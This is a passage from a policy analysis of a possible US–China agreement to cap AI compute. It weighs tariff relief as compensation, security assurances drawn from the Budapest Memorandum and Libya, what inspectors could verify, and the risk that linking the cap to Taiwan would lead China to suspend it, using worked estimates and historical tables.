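Beijing probably would not believe a figure that low. Bauerle Danzman, a political economist, argues in *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026) that the Trump administration has weakened the agencies that write and enforce technology rules because firm commitments would limit its freedom to make deals. That freedom also lets it grant and withdraw relief quickly. In March 2026, for example, Trump threatened to end all trade with Spain over the use of military bases.

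Congress could help by passing a law exempting listed Chinese goods from Section 301 for ten years. A later Congress could repeal the law, but repeal takes much more than an announcement by the trade representative. Members would find it hard to vote for ten years of protection for Chinese exporters, though perhaps less hard than voting to send money to Beijing.

If the United States restored the tariffs, China could retaliate within days by refusing rare earth licences. That threat is probably a large part of why the truce has lasted so far. The threat will weaken as American companies open mines and magnet factories outside China, so tariff relief is fairly safe for two years but may not be for ten.

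### How much compute a tariff cut could buy

If the United States removed a 20% tariff from $30 billion of Chinese goods, American importers would save $6 billion a year. Amiti, Redding and Weinstein (2019), in *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare*, found that American buyers had borne almost all the cost of that year's tariffs, so they would presumably receive most of the saving.

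If Chinese exporters kept a fifth of it through higher prices, they would gain $1.2 billion. If lower prices in American shops also raised sales by half, or $15 billion, and exporters earned 10% on the extra sales, they would gain another $1.5 billion. The total would be $2.7 billion a year, or 9 cents per dollar of goods covered. The table applies this rate to the earlier estimates of losses from giving up compute.

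| What China gives up | Yearly loss | Goods that would need the tariff cut |
|---|---|---|
| A million H100s it has not yet bought | $9.2 billion | $102 billion |
| A million H100s it already owns | $18.2 billion | $202 billion |
| Parity with the United States (4.5 million H100s) | $41 billion | $460 billion |

The United States imported about $440 billion of goods from China in 2024. Tariff cuts on roughly a quarter of that trade could compensate China for the commercial loss of a million chips. The planned cuts, which cover $30 billion of trade, would offset less than a third of that loss, and China is already making equal cuts in return. No tariff cut on this scale could make up for lost parity, and these figures exclude the military value of compute.

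The gains would also go to toy and appliance makers, while ByteDance and Alibaba would lose chips. Beijing could tax the exporters to compensate the AI companies, but export gains would not make up for the military disadvantage of having less compute. To offset that disadvantage, it would want promises about how the United States would use its larger share.

### Assurances, guarantees and the assurance dilemma

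A *security assurance* is a promise of restraint or limited help, such as consultations in a crisis. An *alliance guarantee* commits a state to defend another by force, often with troops stationed where they would be caught in any attack. Japan has a guarantee from the United States, but China could expect only an assurance from the United States, the state it most wants protection from.

Threats depend on assurances too. Schelling (1966) observed in *Arms and Influence* that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes stopping will prevent the shot. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, describes a resulting *assurance dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes to make its threat believable, such as building up forces or stirring up public anger, also make it harder for the target to believe that complying will keep it safe.

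The earlier example of a threat can show this. China valued the small quota at 30, no deal at 40 and avoiding the penalty at 15. Let $q$ be the chance that the United States imposes the penalty if China refuses, and $r$ the chance that it does so even if China complies. China then accepts if

$$30-15r \ge 40-15q, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q-r \ge \tfrac23.$$

If $q$ is 0.7 and $r$ is zero, China gives in. Suppose the United States then hardens its position, raising $q$ to 0.9 and $r$ to 0.3. The threat is now more credible, but China refuses because $q - r$ has fallen from 0.7 to 0.6.

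This is a problem for Goldstein and Salib's proposal to threaten trade restrictions. It is a worse problem for McGuire's plan to widen the American lead before serious talks, because a lead large enough to frighten Beijing into signing would remain after it signed.

### Ukraine's six promises

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. On 5 December 1994 Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum. In connection with Ukraine's entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the other three undertook to:

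- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter
- refrain from economic coercion
- seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine became the victim of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used"
- not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear-armed state
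- consult if a question arose about these commitments

American officials chose the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to fight. The last nuclear warheads had left Ukraine for Russia by June 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. Ukraine asked for consultations that year, and the American and British foreign ministers met its representative in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister refused to attend. Putin argued that the revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022.

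The Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine very little recourse. The duty to seek Security Council action applied only to nuclear aggression, and Russia could veto any such action. The United States and Britain later sent large amounts of weapons, but nothing in the text required them to.

The Budapest Memorandum is evidence of how long an assurance lasts when the state that gave it grows stronger and the recipient has given up its means of resistance. It is a poor test of Pauly's dilemma, because no one had coerced Ukraine with threats of attack. Defenders of the bargain note that Russia controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine gave up weapons it could not readily have used. Ukraine also received reactor fuel and American aid. China would be giving up working chips, so it has more to lose and more reason to ask for something stronger than a duty to consult.

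### Libya after disarmament

Libya is a closer parallel. Muammar Gaddafi's government opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, as American forces prepared to invade Iraq. On 19 December it announced that it would eliminate its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes, give up its longer-range missiles and admit inspectors. George W. Bush responded that leaders who did this would find "an open path to better relations" with the United States. According to Jentleson and Whytock's *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), the diplomacy aimed partly to convince Gaddafi that Washington wanted a change of policy, not of regime.

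Libya received its economic rewards fairly quickly, but its security did not last. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in June 2006. After Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians on 17 March 2011, and Western aircraft began bombing two days later. Rebels killed Gaddafi on 20 October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already in March called Libya's disarmament a trick to make the country easier to invade.

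That accusation is unfounded, because nobody in 2003 was planning for an uprising eight years later. Bush had not promised to protect Gaddafi from his own population, and Libya had been a long way from a working nuclear weapon. But the case still supports Pauly's argument. The invasion of Iraq made the threat to Libya very believable but also showed that Washington was willing to remove governments it disliked. The assurance Gaddafi received covered only one dispute, so it did not protect him when a different one arose.

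China is much better protected than either country. It would keep several hundred nuclear warheads under any compute agreement, and no American assurance has to carry the weight that Gaddafi put on his. (The United States never gave North Korea the formal nuclear assurance it had promised in 1994, which Chinese officials will also remember.)

### What a country with less compute would fear

A state with a smaller quota could reasonably fear that its rival would use the extra compute to plan operations faster, direct more drones or break into its networks. For China, the worst threat would probably be to its nuclear forces. If American AI became good enough at finding mobile missile launchers and submarines in sensor data, or at entering the networks that control them, Beijing could no longer be sure it could retaliate. American leaders might also use this advantage to press harder in a crisis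 without fighting.

The assurances the United States and China have given so far concern human control over military decisions, not compute quotas. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding of 2026 extends this to all major military operations, and Scott Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect it, as AsiaOne reports.

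Both statements are believable because neither government wants software to start a war without its permission. The United States had already adopted human control of nuclear decisions as its own policy in 2022. The statements would be weak compensation for much the same reason, since a promise to do what one would do anyway gives the other side little, though it may reduce the danger of an accident. Human control also doesn't address the fear of an AI lead, because an American general could carefully review and personally approve an excellent AI-written plan without breaking the promise.

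An assurance that addressed the fear would have to restrict what people do with AI. The two governments could promise, for example, not to use AI to attack each other's power grids or nuclear command systems. A partial precedent is the September 2015 agreement, in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye (2016) found in *Red Line Drawn* that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply. But the decline had started about a year before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating it.

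### What inspectors could check

Victims can sometimes detect a cyberattack, which makes that promise easier to check than one about human control. The table compares some possible assurances.

| American promise | What China could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every major operation | Published doctrine, perhaps exercises | Whether that person had the time and information to refuse |
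| No AI-assisted attacks on power grids or nuclear command | Damage and intrusions it discovers | Access that attackers have planted but not used |
| No military work on declared chips | Which programs ran, if the chips carry monitors | Undeclared chips, and finished models copied to military computers |
| A smaller American quota | The number of chips at declared sites | Undeclared sites |

Human control is the hardest to verify. The United States would have to let Chinese inspectors study its command software, which it would never do, and programmers could change the software after the inspectors left. A monitored ban on military work would be stronger, but Chinese officials would worry about the models as much as the chips, because a company could train a model for civilian customers and then sell a copy to the Pentagon.

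The cyber promise also becomes harder to check as the lead grows, because better AI helps an attacker avoid detection. China would therefore be least able to verify the promise when it most needed to.

The military agreement from September 2026 avoids this difficulty by committing the two governments to less. Fortune reports that they will sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum doesn't limit what either government may do with AI, but each side can tell whether the other answers its calls, and a working line could help keep an incident from escalating.

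A smaller American quota is the only promise in the table that reduces the American lead. In the earlier example with 10 million American H100-equivalents and 2 million Chinese ones, sealing 2 million of the American chips under inspection would lower the ratio from 5:1 to 4:1. By the earlier rental estimate, the chips' owners would lose about $36 billion a year, and they would expect the government to cover the loss. A later president could unseal the chips, but inspectors would notice, and China could respond by unsealing some of its own.

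## Linking AI to Taiwan and other core interests

If negotiators link two issues in one deal, a dispute over either can end the whole deal. Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, is the first of China's *core interests*, the issues on which it says it will not compromise. Twice since 2022, China has suspended cooperation on other issues in response to American dealings with Taiwan. A compute agreement would have to last for years, so it would very probably face a dispute of this kind.

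### What China suspended, and for how long

On 1 September 2021, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not be divorced from the relationship as a whole. Wang said Washington wanted this cooperation to be an "oasis", but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry*, 2021). Kerry replied that climate was not a "geostrategic weapon" (Stanway, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*, Reuters, 2021).

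Eleven months later Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 5 August 2022, three days after she landed, China announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on illegal immigrants, criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change, according to *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022).

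The second suspension was of nuclear arms control consultations. The two governments had held one round in November 2023, and on 17 July 2024 China said it would hold off on another because of arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists four arms packages, worth just over $1 billion in total, that Washington had approved since that round, as well as $2 billion in military financing from Congress.

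The table gives the length of seven of these breaks.

| What China suspended | When it resumed | Length of the break |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Counternarcotics cooperation | November 2023 | 15 months |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Repatriation of migrants | First half of 2024 | 17 to 23 months |
| Maritime safety meetings | April 2024 | 20 months |
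| Talks between theatre commanders | September 2024 | 25 months |
| Nuclear arms control consultations | Private meetings in February 2026, a public dialogue announced in November | 19 or 28 months |

Suspended cooperation usually resumed only when the two presidents agreed to it. Xi agreed to resume climate talks when he met Joe Biden in Bali, according to AP's *China, US to resume climate talks halted after Pelosi trip* (2022). A year later in California, they agreed to restore military talks and drug cooperation (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2023). The military meetings then resumed one at a time. The Pentagon hosted the first in January 2024 (Pentagon, 2024), and the last of the four channels to reopen was the commanders' call in September, Global Times reported. Cooperation on migrants also resumed in 2024, according to the Los Angeles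 Times' *U.S. expels 116 Chinese migrants in first ‘large’ flight in 5 years* (2024).

The nuclear entry has two lengths because the length of the break depends on what counts as resuming talks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) treats the November 2023 round as the last US–China meeting on nuclear arms control before Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen. But US and Chinese officials met in Washington and Geneva in February 2026, according to Arab News' *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue*, and Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes further quiet talks that year. Kerry and his Chinese counterpart also stayed in touch informally during the climate break. So the public record probably overstates how far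 the two sides stopped talking.

China broke off drug cooperation with the United States over Taiwan, but resumed it in return for a concession on a different issue. In 2020 Washington had put a Chinese police forensic institute on a trade blacklist over alleged abuses of the Uyghur minority. *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching, 2023) reported that Washington removed the institute the day after the California summit because the listing was a barrier to cooperation. An American official later testified that China had been unwilling to cooperate until then (South China Morning Post, *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis*). Biden, meanwhile, told Xi that American policy on Taiwan had not changed.

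A three-month break in climate talks does little harm. A three-month break in a compute cap is another matter. The climate break lasted 101 days, or about $8.7\times10^{6}$ seconds. If China held a million H100-equivalents and used them without inspection for that long, at the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, it could perform

$$10^{6} \times 4\times10^{14} \times 8.7\times10^{6} \approx 3.5\times10^{27}\ \text{FLOP},$$

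which is 3,500 times the ceiling on a training run in the Scher draft treaty. And that was the shortest of the seven.

Beijing is selective about what it suspends, however. Its eight measures of 2022 halted cooperation on drug enforcement and military hotlines, which Washington wanted badly, but left trade with the United States alone. In November 2024, four months into the arms control halt, Xi still joined Biden in affirming human control over nuclear weapons. If China regarded a compute cap as a favour to the Americans, the cap would be an obvious candidate for the next suspension. China would have less reason to suspend it if doing so also released American laboratories from limits that China valued.

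### Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials say cooperation depends on trust in the whole relationship, and they don't describe any of this as a bargaining tactic. In their view, the United States can't damage that trust on one issue and rely on it on another. Wang told Kerry that Washington had misjudged China as a threat and a rival, and that whoever caused the problem must fix it. In August 2022 the defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, called the cancelled military talks a "necessary warning" and accused Washington of creating crises in the name of managing them (Jiang 2022, *China's Defense Ministry defends cancellation of military talks*). The following year, China Daily reported, Wu said it was "completely delusional" to harm China's interests and expect military exchanges to continue as if nothing had happened.

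China gave a more specific explanation in 2024. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that continued arms sales had undermined mutual trust and compromised the "political atmosphere" for consultations (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He said China would keep communicating if the United States respected its core interests.

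This makes some sense, because arms control talks require a government to reveal things about its forces, and the country asking China to do so also arms Taiwan. The argument works much less well for military hotlines, which are most useful in the crises that lead Beijing to cut them. The State Department replied in 2024 that tying nuclear talks to arms sales raised the risk of an arms race. Alex Wang, a climate expert at UCLA whom Stanway quotes, had similarly argued that if China cuts emissions because doing so benefits China, as its leaders say, tensions with Washington should not slow it down. The same would be true of an AI limit that China wanted for its own safety.

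Taiwan may not be the only reason China suspended the talks. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, Kulacki (2024), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that Lin also mentioned other, unnamed American behaviour, and points to tariffs, technology restrictions and American military activity near China. Kulacki adds that both sides had left the November 2023 round disappointed, the Americans because they learned nothing new about China's arsenal and the Chinese because they saw no sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition". If this is right, a pause in arms sales might not have saved the talks, and general hostility could end a compute agreement without any particular incident.

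### Kissinger's linkage and the Jackson–Vanik amendment

American governments have used the same method. From 1969 Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger made progress on arms control and trade depend on Soviet conduct elsewhere, including in Vietnam and the Middle East, a policy they called linkage. While the policy was in place, the two countries signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons and a trade agreement under which Soviet goods would face the same tariffs as those of most other countries, all in 1972.

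It is unclear how much of this resulted from linkage. The Soviet Union already wanted grain, Western technology and a limit on American missiles, and it feared facing both the United States and China alone. The policy also failed in its broader aim of restraining the Soviet Union in poorer countries, since Soviet arms and Cuban troops went to Angola in 1975 and Ethiopia in 1977. The Soviet Union sometimes did best by keeping issues separate. Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks before the 1972 Moscow summit, but the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev still hosted him and signed the arms control agreements.

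Congress then linked trade to emigration through an amendment sponsored by Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik. The amendment, meant mainly to help Soviet Jews who wanted to leave, denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. It became law in January 1975, and within days the Soviet government rejected the trade agreement, objecting to a condition on its internal affairs that had not been part of the original bargain.

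| Year | Jews who left the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
| 1968 | about 400 |
| 1973 | nearly 35,000 |
| 1975 | about 13,000 |
| 1979 | about 51,000 |
| 1984 | under 1,000 |

Kissinger argued that quiet diplomacy had achieved the rise in emigration up to 1973 and that the amendment undid it. Defenders of the amendment can answer that Jackson had been publicly threatening it since 1972, and that emigration peaked while the law was in force. Neither side can explain the whole pattern. Emigration followed the general state of relations fairly closely, rising when Moscow wanted something from Washington and falling after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

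Because of that invasion, Jimmy Carter also asked the Senate to set aside the next arms treaty, SALT II. The Senate never approved it, but both countries mostly kept to its limits until 1986. A limit can therefore last after its formal agreement fails if both sides still prefer it to a race and can monitor each other, as they did then by satellite.

The amendment applied to China as well. From 1980 until the early 2000s, China received normal US tariff rates only under a waiver that the president had to renew every year. If the United States offered tariff relief in exchange for a compute quota, Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask what conditions Congress might later attach to that relief.

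### The odds that a bundle survives

Suppose each linked matter has a 10% chance each year of a rupture that ends the whole bargain, independently of the others. With $n$ linked matters, the chance that the bargain survives $t$ years is

$$0.9^{\,nt}.$$

| Linked matters | Survives five years | Survives ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 35% |
| 2 | 35% | 12% |
| 3 | 21% | 4% |

A compute cap tied to tariffs and Taiwan would have about a 20% chance of lasting five years, compared with 60% for the cap alone.

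The weakest assumption is that the three risks are independent. A blockade of Taiwan would wreck both trade and AI talks, whatever the treaty's terms. If all three matters always ruptured together, the bundle would have the same 59% chance of surviving as any one of them. For positively related risks, the true figure lies between 21% and 59%. This weakens the case against linkage, but also the case for separation, because a cap that didn't mention Taiwan would still be exposed to a crisis there. The 10% figure may itself be too low for Taiwan, given two suspensions in about five years.

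### Taiwan as part of the price

Washington could in principle offer China a direct concession on Taiwan, such as fewer arms sales. Beijing would value that highly. In February 2026, it privately warned that a possible $20 billion sale could derail Trump's visit, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

A US concession on Taiwan would be a bad side payment. The United States said in a 1982 joint communiqué that it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually, but ten years later George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters. American law also commits the government to making defensive weapons available to Taiwan, so Beijing would have to discount any similar promise heavily. The United States could lose a great deal too, because a deal that made the island easier to seize would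 put TSMC's chip factories at risk. The harm would fall first on Taiwan's 23 million people, who would have no seat at the talks.

A compute cap can't avoid the issue of Taiwan altogether, because inspectors would need to count chips at factories there and Beijing does not recognise its government. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a workable precedent. Although Taiwan is not a member, the agency has inspected its nuclear plants for decades under an arrangement that also involves the United States.

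### Ways to keep AI separate

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander advise the two governments to keep AI risk talks separate from export controls and not to bargain in them at all. Technical experts would compare methods for testing models and limiting misuse, and neither side would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander reject trading better chips for Chinese limits on open-source models. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a good outcome, which each government would have followed without the other.

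This is sound advice for a dialogue. If neither side makes a concession, neither can withdraw one, although Beijing could still cancel the meetings, as it did with the military ones. But a compute quota is the sort of negotiated restraint that MacCarthy and Schonander want to exclude from the talks. They also say that safety talks should not be used to limit what Chinese models can do, which rules out a smaller Chinese quota.

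A self-contained fund would do more to protect an actual cap. All compensation would come from an account with its own board, like the joint account described earlier, so that a tariff dispute could not interrupt payments. The Montreal Protocol suggests that such arrangements can survive bad relations. China's eight countermeasures did not affect the treaty or its fund, and seven weeks after Pelosi's visit the US Senate approved the amendment that extends the treaty to HFCs. A fund with two members would lack some of this protection, which comes from having nearly 200 members, because a country that leaves the treaty harms many governments with which it has no dispute.

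To slow down suspensions, the treaty could require 120 days' notice before either side suspended inspections, with inspections and payments continuing in the meantime. A government that needed to show anger could still announce a suspension immediately, then let it lapse once tempers cooled. The 101-day climate break would have ended within the notice period, but none of the others would have. Kerry said in E&E News' *Biden’s thaw with China could shape the climate talks* that formal climate talks could restart only through Biden and Xi, so it would also help if a suspension expired automatically after six months unless the government renewed it. No clause can stop a state that is determined to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but in 2003 North Korea claimed that one day was enough because it had used up the other 89 in 1993.

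Negotiators could also link issues when they sign the agreement and separate them afterwards. If the United States later withdrew a tariff cut, China would draw an agreed sum from a compensation account and the compute cap would continue. The tariff dispute would then no longer be a reason to end the cap, provided the account held enough money.

### Too little to sign

All of these remedies limit what the bargain can include, and China may not sign what is left. Under the invented numbers used throughout, China refuses a cap offered on its own, so it doesn't help that such a cap, if signed, would have a 59% chance of lasting five years.

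If each issue in a five-year deal carries a 10% yearly risk of ending the whole deal, a cap alone would complete an average of 3.7 years and a bundle of three issues would complete 2.1. Linkage is then worth the extra fragility if it multiplies the chance of signature by more than about 1.7. If China has a 20% chance of signing an AI-only deal, the bundle needs a chance of at least 35%. The threshold should be somewhat higher in practice, because a cap that collapses halfway may leave both governments more suspicious than if they had never tried.

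The United States could compensate China without linking a second issue by accepting a smaller compute quota itself. China has taken a similar position on nuclear weapons. Trump said on 19 November that when he asks China to stop building warheads, the Chinese ask whether he will cut the American arsenal by 2,000. He called that "a hard thing to do for me". A smaller American quota would expose the cap to one set of disputes instead of three, but American companies would resist it at least as strongly as they would any tariff cut.
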